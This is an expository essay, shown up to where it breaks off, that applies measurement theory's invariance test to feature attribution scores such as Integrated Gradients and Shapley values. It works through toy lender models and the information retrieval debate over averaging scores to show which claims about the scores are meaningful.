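# When a feature attribution score supports a meaningful statement about a model

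## Attribution scores and the idea of a meaningful statement

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. A model takes an input made up of features, such as the entries on a loan application or the pixels of an image, and returns a number. An attribution method then gives each feature an attribution score, which people read as that feature's contribution to the prediction. The set of scores for one prediction is called an explanation. A lender might use an explanation to see which entries counted against an applicant, and a developer might use one to check whether an image classifier relies on the background.

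People then use the scores to claim that income lowered the result, that age mattered twice as much as savings, or that any feature scoring below 0.1 is safe to ignore. Some of these statements report a fact about the model, while others are true only because of the scale someone chose for the numbers, much as one day can be "twice as warm" as another in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius. Measurement theory has a test for telling the two apart. Applying it to attribution scores requires knowing how the scores are produced.

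### Three ways to compute a score

$F$ denotes the model, $x$ the input being explained, and $x_i$ the $i$-th feature of $x$. $F$ returns a single number. For a classifier with several classes, $F$ is the output for one class, often the logit, which is the raw class score before it is converted to a probability.

The simplest score is the gradient:

$$\text{gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

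The gradient with respect to feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly from its current value and the other features stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used gradients of class probabilities as local explanations, while *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses the gradient of the logit. For a linear model, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, the gradient with respect to each feature is its weight $w_i$, whatever the input.

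In other models, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that, so the gradient at $x=2$ is 0. This correctly describes the effect of a small change at that point, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

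The second person has a comparison in mind. The input or distribution of inputs used for that comparison is called the reference, though the literature also uses "baseline" and "background". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference on the grounds that people who blame a cause are implicitly comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. They suggest an all-black image for an image model, and a vector of zeros in place of the words for a text model. Other users average over a sample of the training data. Any report of the scores should state the reference, because changing it changes the question being asked.

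Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, builds the reference $x'$ into the formula:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, it traces a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the reference to the input. In the ReLU example with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

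That 1 equals the change in the output. This follows from completeness, the property that the scores sum to the output for the input minus the output for the reference.

$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$ under the method in use. For Integrated Gradients, the chain rule shows that the output changes along the line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in output, which therefore equals the sum of the scores.

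Completeness is also called "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in some machine learning papers. People rely on it heavily when they interpret scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats it as the property that gives a score's size and sign their meaning, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses it to interpret each score as a portion of the change in output. A score of 0.3 from a complete method is 0.3 units of a known total change in output. Plain gradients lack this property. In the ReLU example, the only gradient is 0, although the output changed by 1.

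The third method comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Lloyd Shapley introduced the solution that bears his name in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". In attribution the features take the place of the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their actual values while the method treats the others as absent, and $v(S)$ is the resulting output. The easiest way to make a feature absent is to give it its value in the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley, one of several that can give very different scores. With $N$ for the set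 of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The features can be switched from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in any order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average, over all orders, of the change in the output when $i$ is switched. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

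Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose a lender's model looks only at whether an applicant has a steady income ($x_1$) and savings ($x_2$), coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and computes

$$F(x) = 10 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

The applicant has both, and the reference is an applicant with neither. There are four coalitions:

| Features at their actual values | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
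| income only | 13 |
| savings only | 11 |
| income and savings | 16 |

If income comes first, the output goes from 10 to 13 and then to 16, so income adds 3 and savings adds 3. If savings comes first, the output goes from 10 to 11 and then to 16, so savings adds 1 and income adds 5. The averages are 4 for income and 2 for savings. They sum to 6, which is 16 minus 10, as completeness requires. Each feature gets half of the 2 points that the model adds only when both are present.

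Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here if the two features can vary continuously between 0 and 1. The gradients along the line are $3+2\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, which average 4 and 2. The two methods don't always agree, however. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, $F(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Switching on either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, so the whole change of 1 goes to whichever feature is switched on second, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. But on the straight line from reference to input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it 1 and the second feature 0.

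Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, which fixes their total but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division here is "somewhat subjective". The statement "the second feature contributed nothing" is true of one set of scores and false of the other, even though the model, input and reference are the same.

Uniqueness theorems do not settle which attribution method to use, because each method has its own. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, considers explanations that add up one effect per feature. It proves that, under a fixed rule about what it means for a feature to be absent, only the Shapley value combines completeness with two further conditions: a feature missing from the input gets no score, and a feature's score never falls when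 a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. Each theorem singles out a method only once the user accepts its conditions, and nothing in the mathematics forces a user to accept one set of conditions over the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which need to be reported with any ranking of features.

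### Numbers that stand for relations

Measurement theory starts from the observation that people use relations among numbers to represent relations among things, but not every relation among the numbers has a counterpart among the things. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains this with rigid rods. If two rods lie side by side with their left ends aligned, one may stick out on the right. We can record such comparisons by giving each rod a number, with longer rods getting larger numbers.

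Many sets of numbers can represent the order of three rods by length, but fewer sets work as the numbers have to represent more facts. Both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 5, 9 give the right order. If the third rod is also exactly as long as the first two laid end to end, and addition has to represent laying rods end to end, then 1, 5, 9 no longer works, because 1 plus 5 is not 9. The numbers 1, 2, 3 still work, and so do 2.54, 5.08, 7.62, which are the same lengths in centimetres if the first set was in inches.

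An admissible transformation replaces one faithful assignment of numbers with another, changing the numerical description but not the facts being measured. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, organise the subject around two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the relations in question, and the second is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing them. The scale type, defined as the class of admissible transformations, answers the second. Four scale types matter for attribution scores.

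| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | order |
| Interval | $x \mapsto ax+b$, with $a>0$ | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | order, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | $x \mapsto ax$, with $a>0$ | mass, length | order, sign and all ratios |
| Absolute | none except leaving $x$ alone | the number of people in a room | everything, including the number itself |

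Suppes and Zinnes allow decreasing as well as increasing functions for ordinal scales, since a reversed ranking holds the same information. Most other writers allow only increasing functions. The narrower rule is the sensible one for attribution scores, because a reversal would swap the features that raised the output with those that lowered it.

The letters $a$ and $b$ in the table correspond to choices that somebody had to make. Measuring temperature with a thermometer requires choosing both where zero lies and how large a degree is. With a balance, zero mass is already fixed, so only the unit has to be chosen, and counting requires neither choice.

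### The invariance test

*Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) contrasts two statements about the sun. Whether the sun's mass is greater than $10^6$ depends on the unit, but the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth in any unit. Suppes proposed using this difference as the criterion for whether a statement has empirical meaning.

Suppes and Zinnes turned the proposal into the definition in common use, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of its numbers. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, use the same definition and add that, when a statement involves several scales, one must transform each independently. Theorists still argue over whether invariance is all there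 is to meaning, but Roberts and colleagues report wide agreement that it is at least desirable.

A standard example is temperature. In Fahrenheit, 80 degrees is twice 40 degrees, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, whose ratio is 6. The statement "this day is twice as hot as that one" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, even though the weather is the same, which makes it meaningless in the technical sense. The ratio changes because the conversion subtracts 32 before it rescales, and subtracting a constant from two numbers changes their ratio. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is not arbitrary, the ratio of the two temperatures is about 1.08, and this ratio describes something physical.

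A writer can always fix the sentence by naming the scale. "The Fahrenheit reading is twice as high" is true. Suppes and Zinnes accept this but point out that it achieves little, because the sentence now describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale, and no meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit was the right one.

One counterexample is enough to show that a statement is meaningless, but showing that it is meaningful requires an argument that covers all admissible transformations. For example, "the sum of $p$ and $q$ exceeds $r$" is meaningful if the numbers are masses, because multiplying all three by the same positive constant cannot affect the comparison. The statement is meaningless if they are temperatures. If the readings are 1, 2 and 2, the sum of the first two is 3, which exceeds the third. Moving the zero point so that every reading drops by one gives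 0, 1 and 1, and the sum no longer exceeds the third.

A statement can be meaningful even if it relies on adding temperatures. "January's mean maximum temperature was higher than February's" compares two means, each computed by addition, and it passes the test because shifting the zero point moves both means by the same amount. Suppes and Zinnes stress that one cannot judge an arithmetical operation apart from the statement in which it occurs. Likewise, whether one may add attribution scores, average them or divide one by another depends on what the resulting sentence claims.

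Ordinal scales allow the least arithmetic. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test scores only rank people, and who divides each score by the person's age. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, which gives quotients of about 0.43 and 0.58. But any numbers in the same order would have served equally well as test scores. If the 3 were a 6, the test would still rank the twelve-year-old higher, but the quotients would be about 0.86 and 0.58, which puts the seven-year-old ahead.

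A statement can pass the test and be false, so a reviewer who has established that a claim is meaningful still has to check whether it is true. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1,000 times what it was a year ago", which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* reproduces an older example from Roberts, the claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo.

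### From differences to scores

Temperatures on an interval scale do not have meaningful ratios, but differences between temperatures do. If every reading $x$ becomes $ax+b$, the difference between two readings becomes

$$(ax_1 + b) - (ax_2 + b) = a(x_1 - x_2)$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving only the factor $a$, so differences on an interval scale form a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes check this with readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three successive days. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is again 0.95.

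If one climate policy achieves a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit, it also does so in Celsius, because a decrease is a difference between two temperatures. Decreases of 11 and 10 degrees Fahrenheit are decreases of 6.11 and 5.56 degrees Celsius, and the first is 10% larger in both units. This is easy to miss, and Roberts and colleagues themselves suggest that such a comparison could hold in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius.

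Attribution scores from a complete method add up to a difference, $F(x) - F(x')$, so the cancellation matters for them. Suppose the zero and the unit of the lender's output are arbitrary, so the lender could equally have used $5F - 50$. The outputs for the four coalitions then change from 10, 13, 11 and 16 to 0, 15, 5 and 30. The Shapley values become 20 for income and 10 for savings. Both are five times their previous values, so income's score is still twice that of savings. By contrast, the applicant's output was 1.6 times the reference output, but the reference output is now 0, so that ratio is undefined.

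Completeness alone does not guarantee this for the individual scores. A method that always gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second feature whatever is left is complete by construction. It yields 1 and 5 on the original outputs but 1 and 29 on the rescaled outputs, so the ratio between the scores depends on the lender's choice of unit. The Shapley value avoids this problem because every term in its formula is a difference between two outputs, so $b$ cancels and $a$ factors out. Integrated Gradients avoids it because differentiation removes $b$ and multiplies every gradient by $a$. For both methods, if the output has an interval scale, the scores in an explanation have a ratio scale. If the unit of the output is fixed and only its zero is arbitrary, the scores do not change, and their scale is absolute.

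The result depends on the output having at least an interval scale. Suppose the lender uses the output only to rank applicants, so any strictly increasing relabelling would work equally well. One such relabelling leaves 10, 11 and 13 unchanged and turns 16 into 100. The Shapley values are then 46 for income and 44 for savings. "Income contributed twice as much as savings" was true before the relabelling and is false after it, although the ranking of applicants is unchanged.

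People compute attribution scores from other numbers instead of assigning them to things directly. Suppes and Zinnes call this derived measurement, and their example is density, which is mass divided by volume. Once the units of mass and volume are fixed, the density scale changes only with those units. Likewise, the admissible transformations of attribution scores are the ones that follow from admissible transformations of the output, and they act on the whole explanation at once. Doubling the score for income while leaving the score for savings alone is not admissible, because no change in the zero or unit of the output would have that effect.

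The scores alone therefore do not determine their scale type. Suppes and Zinnes point out that, in measurement generally, the admissible transformations of a list of numbers depend on the relations the numbers represent. An explanation that reads "income 4, savings 2" supports a claim about ratios if differences in the lender's output represent something, but not if the output represents only an order.

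## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

Before testing a claim, a reviewer has to settle what it means. As written, the claim "the model relies on postcode" has no clear truth condition, so two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it relies on postcode.

The remedy is to rewrite the sentence until it is clear what would make it false. The postcode claim could be about the attribution score as the method defines it, about how the model's output responds when someone changes an input, or about the world the data came from.

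| What the claim is about | A version with a truth condition | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The score as defined | For this applicant, with a named approved applicant as the reference, postcode has the largest Shapley value in absolute size | A correct computation in which another feature scores higher |
| The model's behaviour | Replacing only the postcode entry with that of the next district would turn this refusal into an approval | Making the change and getting another refusal |
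| The world | Among applicants alike in every other recorded respect, those in this postcode default more often | Repayment records with no such difference |

One of these statements can be true while the others are false. In the lender's model $F(x) = 10 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, income's Shapley value is 4 for the applicant who has both income and savings. Removing that applicant's income lowers the output by 5 points, from 16 to 11. Giving an income to someone with neither raises it by 3, from 10 to 13. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, and no single change to the income entry moves the output by 4. So although income's Shapley value is 4, it is false that the output would be 4 points lower without the income.

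Integrated Gradients can give a feature a score of 0 even when setting that feature to its reference value changes the output. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). The second feature gets a score of 0, but changing it from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### A feature the model uses for no reason in the world

A model can use an input that, by itself, has no relation to the outcome in the world. The clearest example is a suppressor variable, which improves predictions because the model can use it to cancel noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues (2014) warned about such variables in a paper on interpreting the weights of linear models in brain imaging, where one channel may pick up a signal mixed with noise and another only the noise.

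The same thing can happen to a lender. Suppose an applicant's recorded pay $x_1$ is a regular salary $s$ plus a one-off bonus $d$, and a second entry $x_2$ records the bonus alone. Suppose also that ability to repay depends only on the salary, and that bonuses are unrelated to salaries. The best model subtracts one entry from the other:

$$F(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

Knowing only someone's bonus would not help the lender, but the bonus has a weight of −1, the same size as the weight on pay. For an applicant with a salary of 30 and a bonus of 5, and a reference of zero for both entries, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give pay a score of 35 and the bonus a score of −5.

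The method has described the model correctly. The model uses the bonus, and editing that entry from 5 to 6 lowers the output by 1. But a lender would be wrong to conclude that people with bonuses are worse risks. Even the claim that a larger bonus would have hurt this applicant is false, because an actual bonus of 6 would raise both entries by 1 and leave the output at 30.

A claim about the world needs evidence about the world, and computing the scores more carefully does not provide it. Once the model, the input and the reference are fixed, the scores would be the same even if the repayment records had come out differently.

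### Conventions, parts of the question and sources of error

Any score depends on several choices, which should not all be treated the same way. To classify a choice, it helps to imagine two analysts who make it differently and ask what they disagree about. If they agree on all the facts but express them in different numbers, the choice is a convention. If they have answered different questions, and both may be right, the choice is part of the question. If they have asked the same question and at most one of them is right, the choice is a source of error.

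The lender's model has an example of each, starting from scores of 4 for income and 2 for savings.

| Kind of choice | What changes | New scores (income, savings) | What the report owes its reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | The lender writes the output as $5F - 50$ | 20, 10 | A claim that holds either way |
| Part of the question | The reference becomes an applicant with income but no savings | 0, 3 | The reference, named in the claim |
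| Source of error | The analyst approximates Integrated Gradients with ten gradients | 3.9, 1.9 | A margin of error, or more steps |

With the new reference, income scores 0 because the two applicants no longer differ in income. The error in the last row comes from averaging the gradients at $\alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$ instead of computing the integral. It is detectable because the scores add up to 5.8, while completeness requires them to add up to the change in output, which is 6. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for rates from AI safety tests in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that these rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities being estimated are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

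The invariance test applies only to conventions, so misclassifying a choice as a convention or as part of the question can reverse the result. "Income contributed more than savings" is true with the original reference and false with the new one, so the test classifies the sentence as meaningless if the reference is treated as a convention. But if the reference is treated as part of the question, it belongs in the sentence, and "compared with an applicant who has neither, income contributed more than savings" is both meaningful and true.

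Some choices look like conventions because analysts make them for convenience, but they change the question. In Hand's example, a statistician comparing two diets for calves might take logarithms of the weights so that they fit a normal distribution better. The analysis then compares mean logarithms instead of mean weights, but farmers are not paid by the logarithm of the weight, a point Hand traces to the statistician Yates.

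Whether a choice is part of the question or a source of error can depend on the claim. If the claim is about the score as defined, the choice between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value is part of the question. If the claim is about what happens when someone edits an entry, the method is a way to find out, and it can give the wrong answer. The random seed used in training works similarly. Another seed gives a different model, and so a different question, when the claim is about the model now in use, but the seed is a source of error when the claim is about what the training procedure tends to produce.

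A convention is part of the model's description, so to test a claim against it, a reviewer has to change the description, recompute the scores and then check the claim again. If the lender adds 7 to every output, the Shapley values are still 4 and 2. Adding 7 to the scores instead would give 11 and 9, which no change in the zero or unit of the output produces. A reviewer therefore has to derive the scale type of the scores for each method and convention, and can't copy it from the output.

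### Does the number mirror something, or does the procedure define it?

So far the numbers have represented relations that exist whether or not anyone measures them, such as those between the lengths of rods. Measurement theorists call this the representational view. On the rival operational view, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, so the number doesn't have to match anything else. Hand quotes Herbert Dingle's definition of a measurement as "any precisely specified operation that yields a number".

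Hand gives the example of ten rocks numbered 1 to 10 from softest to hardest, according to which scratches which. A new rock gets the number of the softest rock in the set that is harder than it. Averaging these numbers makes no sense on the representational view, since only their order reflects anything about the rocks. The operational view allows it, because anyone with the same ten rocks can reproduce the average and use it to predict the average for other samples.

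Hand concludes that the invariance test does not apply in the operational view. The test compares equally faithful ways of assigning numbers, but an operationalist recognises only the numbers the instrument produced. Transforming them amounts to using a different instrument, so different results would not be surprising.

Attribution scores can reasonably be called operational. Economists sometimes build a price index by listing conditions it should satisfy and deriving the formulas that satisfy them. Representational theory also starts from axioms, but those axioms describe how the measured objects behave. Hand classes the price-index approach as operational because its axioms describe desirable properties of the index. The uniqueness theorems for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients take the same approach. Completeness and equal treatment of interchangeable features are requirements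 on the scores, which can be met however the model behaves.

The scores are calculated from facts about the model that anyone can check by running it. For example, income raises the lender's output from 10 to 13 when savings are absent. If differences in that output represent something, so does this increase of 3. The Shapley value of 4 combines two such facts by a rule somebody chose. Hand similarly treats statements about groups of objects as operational definitions of how to combine the individual values.

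An operational reading is safer for a reviewer. "Income's Shapley value, with this reference and this output, is 4" needs no defence beyond a full description of the procedure, but it tells the reader little. Hand accepts that an operational measurement must be justified by its ability to predict other things. An attribution score should most obviously predict what the model does when an input changes, and impossibility theorems show that completeness does not guarantee that it will. Hand also warns that researchers may use one name for subtly different procedures and so reach different conclusions, which is a clear risk with the term "feature importance".

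A report can mislead when it defines a score only by how it is computed but words its conclusion as if the score measured a property of the model. For example, "The model weighs income twice as heavily as savings" reads as a finding about the model, so anyone who writes it has to show that it doesn't depend on how the lender chose to express the model's output.

A similar choice comes up elsewhere in AI evaluation. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts realists, who treat "capability" as a property of the system that benchmarks are meant to detect, with operationalists, who define it as performance on the benchmark. Perrier favors a cautious realism, under which consistent and predictive results count as evidence that the property exists. Attribution is easier than capability in one respect, because anyone who can run the model can observe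 directly how it responds to a changed input.

### Objections to the invariance test

The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales in the 1940s, also listed the statistics that each scale permits. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object that data do not come with a scale type attached. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a label when she checked it against her own ticket. She then used it as a count when she looked around and said there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. Another guest, who held ticket 56, used only the order of the numbers when he realized he had arrived too early to win.

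The objection is correct, and it counts more against Stevens's lists than against the invariance test. The test applies to statements, so its result already depends on the question being asked. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend reaching a conclusion first and then checking whether the scale it requires is plausible for the data. A reviewer is in this position, since somebody else has already reached the conclusion. Hand still prefers to treat scale type as a property of the data. Comparing two sticks uses only the order of their lengths, but that doesn't make length an ordinal scale. This disagreement matters little for attribution, since on both accounts a claim about ratios requires more than a claim about order.

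Velleman and Wilkinson also complain that the rule hinders discovery. Analysts have learned useful things from statistics that Stevens would have forbidden, and a scientist ought to be open to any pattern. Hand agrees about looking for hypotheses but disagrees about testing them, because a pattern that appears under only one arbitrary choice of numbers is unlikely to be of empirical interest. This division seems right for attribution too. A developer hunting for a bug can sort features by any score. If the list leads to a bug, the report can present the bug itself as evidence and doesn't need to include the list.

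A harder case is when two respectable scales disagree. Velleman and Wilkinson take this case from the psychologist Anderson, who pointed out that one can measure a process by its duration or its speed. Suppose the walkers in two groups each cover 12 kilometres. The two in the first group take 1 hour and 6 hours, and the two in the second both take 3 hours. The first group is slower by average time (3.5 hours against 3) but faster by average speed (7 kilometres an hour against 4). Hand replies that speed and duration are different attributes, so these are two questions with two answers. If a researcher expected the answers to match, they must be interested in something for which both measures give only an order, and averages of either are then unsafe. As in the sorting problem, researchers need to decide whether they care about speed or duration before they have a question to answer.

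### Scales between ordinal and interval

*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) argues that the step from ordinal to interval is too coarse, the objection with the most practical consequences for attribution. When only the order is known, a comparison of averages can depend on which numbers represent that order. Three minerals with Mohs hardness 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three minerals of hardness 3. Replacing each number $h$ with $2^h$ keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. One group's average stays higher under every increasing transformation only if its distribution dominates the other's, meaning that the share of minerals at or below each level of hardness is never larger than in the other group and is smaller for at least one level.

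But researchers often know more about a scale than the order of its values. Friedrich Mohs thought that the gaps on his scale were fairly similar except for the last, and later measurements largely confirmed this. Someone who knows that no gap is three or more times as large as any other can rule out every transformation that would produce such a gap. If they have to call the scale ordinal because it is not quite interval, the rule will forbid sound conclusions. Larroulet Philippi argues that banning all inferences from the averages makes sense only for someone certain that the gaps are wildly unequal, and hardly any researcher is certain of that.

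Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, replies that measurement theory never imposed the ban. Some theorems leave few scale types available, but they rest on modelling choices, such as assuming that the attribute forms a continuum and that every admissible transformation has an admissible inverse. Larroulet Philippi's example of an intermediate scale drops the second assumption. It admits only increasing functions that never curve upwards, which includes the square root but not its inverse, squaring. Rizza points out that measurement theorists already study such cases. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Larroulet Philippi is criticising the textbook classification, and Rizza agrees that nobody is obliged to use it.

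For a reviewer the upshot is to write down the transformations that the case leaves open and not to choose from a list of four scale types. The lender shows what this can gain. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the steps in creditworthiness that correspond to the outputs going from 10 to 11, from 11 to 13 and from 13 to 16. Working through the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{a + 2b + c}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad \frac{\phi_{\text{income}}}{\phi_{\text{savings}}} = 1 + \frac{2b}{a + c}$$

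If the lender knows only the order of the four outputs, the steps can be any positive numbers and the ratio can be anything above 1. The statement "income contributed more than savings" is then meaningful, but "income contributed twice as much as savings" is not. If the lender also knows that no step is more than three times as large as another, the ratio ranges from 4/3 (when $b = 1$ and $a = c = 3$) to 4 (when $b = 3$ and $a = c = 1$). "Income contributed at least a third more than savings" is then meaningful and true, although the output has no interval scale.

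With more features the algebra gets unwieldy, but a computer can search instead. Hand suggests this for a clinical trial that graded symptoms as none, mild, moderate or severe. The search fixes none at 0 and severe at 1, tries every pair of values in between for mild and moderate that keeps the order, and checks whether the conclusion ever changes.

### The dispute in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have recently been arguing over whether to adopt the invariance test. One of the field's standard measures is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. A results page scores 1 if its first relevant result is at the top, ½ if it is in second place, and 0 if there is none. Researchers average these scores over many queries to decide which search engine is better.

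*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) argues that reciprocal rank and most other popular measures are not interval scales, so decades of published averages may be unsound. The paper proposes replacing each score with its position in an ordered list of all the scores the measure can produce. On standard test collections, this changed an average of about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

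For example, suppose one search engine puts the first relevant result in position 1 for one query and position 4 for another, while a second engine puts it in position 2 for both. The first engine has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but the second has the better mean position (2 versus 2.5).

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends averaging scores such as reciprocal rank, whose possible values are unequally spaced. Suppose a university pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The gaps are unequal, but the university can still compute its average salary. Moffat then imagines a search company that learns from market research that users would pay 1 cent for a page with the first relevant result at the top, half a cent if it comes second, a third of a cent if it comes third, and so on. Mean reciprocal rank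 is then the average revenue per query, in cents. Equal spacing would imply that slipping from position 99 to 100 is as bad for a user as slipping from 1 to 2, which Moffat finds implausible.

Both sides invoke a parable that Frederic Lord published in 1953. A professor sells football players their shirt numbers, the first-year students complain that theirs are too low, and a statistician averages the numbers, saying they "don't remember where they came from". Moffat answers that people who do know where their numbers came from, and can justify them, may use them. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, cite Scholten and Borsboom, who argue that the statistician's averages work because the complaint is about the machine that issued the numbers and whether somebody tampered with it. That is a different attribute,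 belonging to the machine rather than the players, and it does have an interval scale. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr add that Moffat uses "meaningful" to mean sensible or credible, rather than in its technical sense.

Ferrante and colleagues are right about the word, but their insistence that an interval scale must have equally spaced values seems too strong. It leads them to deny that the university may average its salaries. A comparison of average pay comes out the same in dollars and in euros, however unequal the gaps between grades, so it passes the test they endorse. A claim about average academic rank fails that test, because the salaries are just one of many sets of increasing numbers that could label the ranks.

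The search engines raise the same issue. If reciprocal rank only puts result pages in order of quality, relabelling the scores can reverse a comparison of averages. If it measures what a page is worth to a user, comparing averages is fine, but somebody has to show that users value pages in those proportions. Moffat accepts that this must be shown, though the market research in the example is invented. The 25% figure shows that the choice matters in practice, but not which choice is right. Evidence about users would do more to settle that than further argument about scale types.

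### Writing the claim down in full

Perrier proposes a practice that would have exposed this disagreement sooner. Anyone who makes a measurement claim about an AI system should declare four things: the objects and relations being measured, the numbers used for them, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the measurement's content unchanged. Perrier's examples include leaderboard rankings, which are ordinal, and energy consumption, which has a ratio scale.

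For the claim "compared with an applicant who has neither, income contributed twice as much as savings to this applicant's output", the declaration might read as follows:

- **Objects and relations:** the lender's model with each of the four coalitions, and the sizes of the differences between its outputs.
- **Numbers:** the real numbers, with their order and ratios.
- **Mapping:** the Shapley value, with the applicant who has neither income nor savings as the reference.
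- **Transformations:** multiplying both scores by the same positive number, derived from changes in the zero and unit of the output.

The entry for objects and relations is hard to fill in. A lender who uses the output only to rank applicants cannot honestly list the sizes of differences there, and without them the last entry no longer follows. Perrier also requires the mapping to preserve the relations of interest, which is difficult for an attribution method. In the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, a feature can get a score of 0 even though removing it changes the output, and it is not obvious which relation in the model that score corresponds to. An author who can't name one can still report the score as the result of a procedure. The declaration has no entry for error, so a reviewer would need to add how many gradients or coalitions the analyst sampled and how much the scores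 might change with more samples.

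## Choosing the output scale

A lender can write one prediction in several forms. A model that expects an applicant to repay might report a probability of 0.88, odds of 7.4 to 1, or log-odds of 2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

The output scale is the form of the model's output that the analyst passes to the attribution method. All three forms rank applicants in the same order, so a lender who only needs a ranking can use any of them. But explanations computed on different scales can differ on which feature mattered more, or even on whether a feature helped or hurt.

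### New zeros and new units

The mildest change replaces the output $F$ with $aF+b$, where $a$ is positive. As explained earlier, this multiplies every Shapley value and every Integrated Gradients score by $a$. The same holds for any method that is complete and linear and also gives no score to a feature that never affects the output. A linear method gives a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of their scores, so

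$$\phi_i(aF+b) = a\,\phi_i(F) + \phi_i(b)$$

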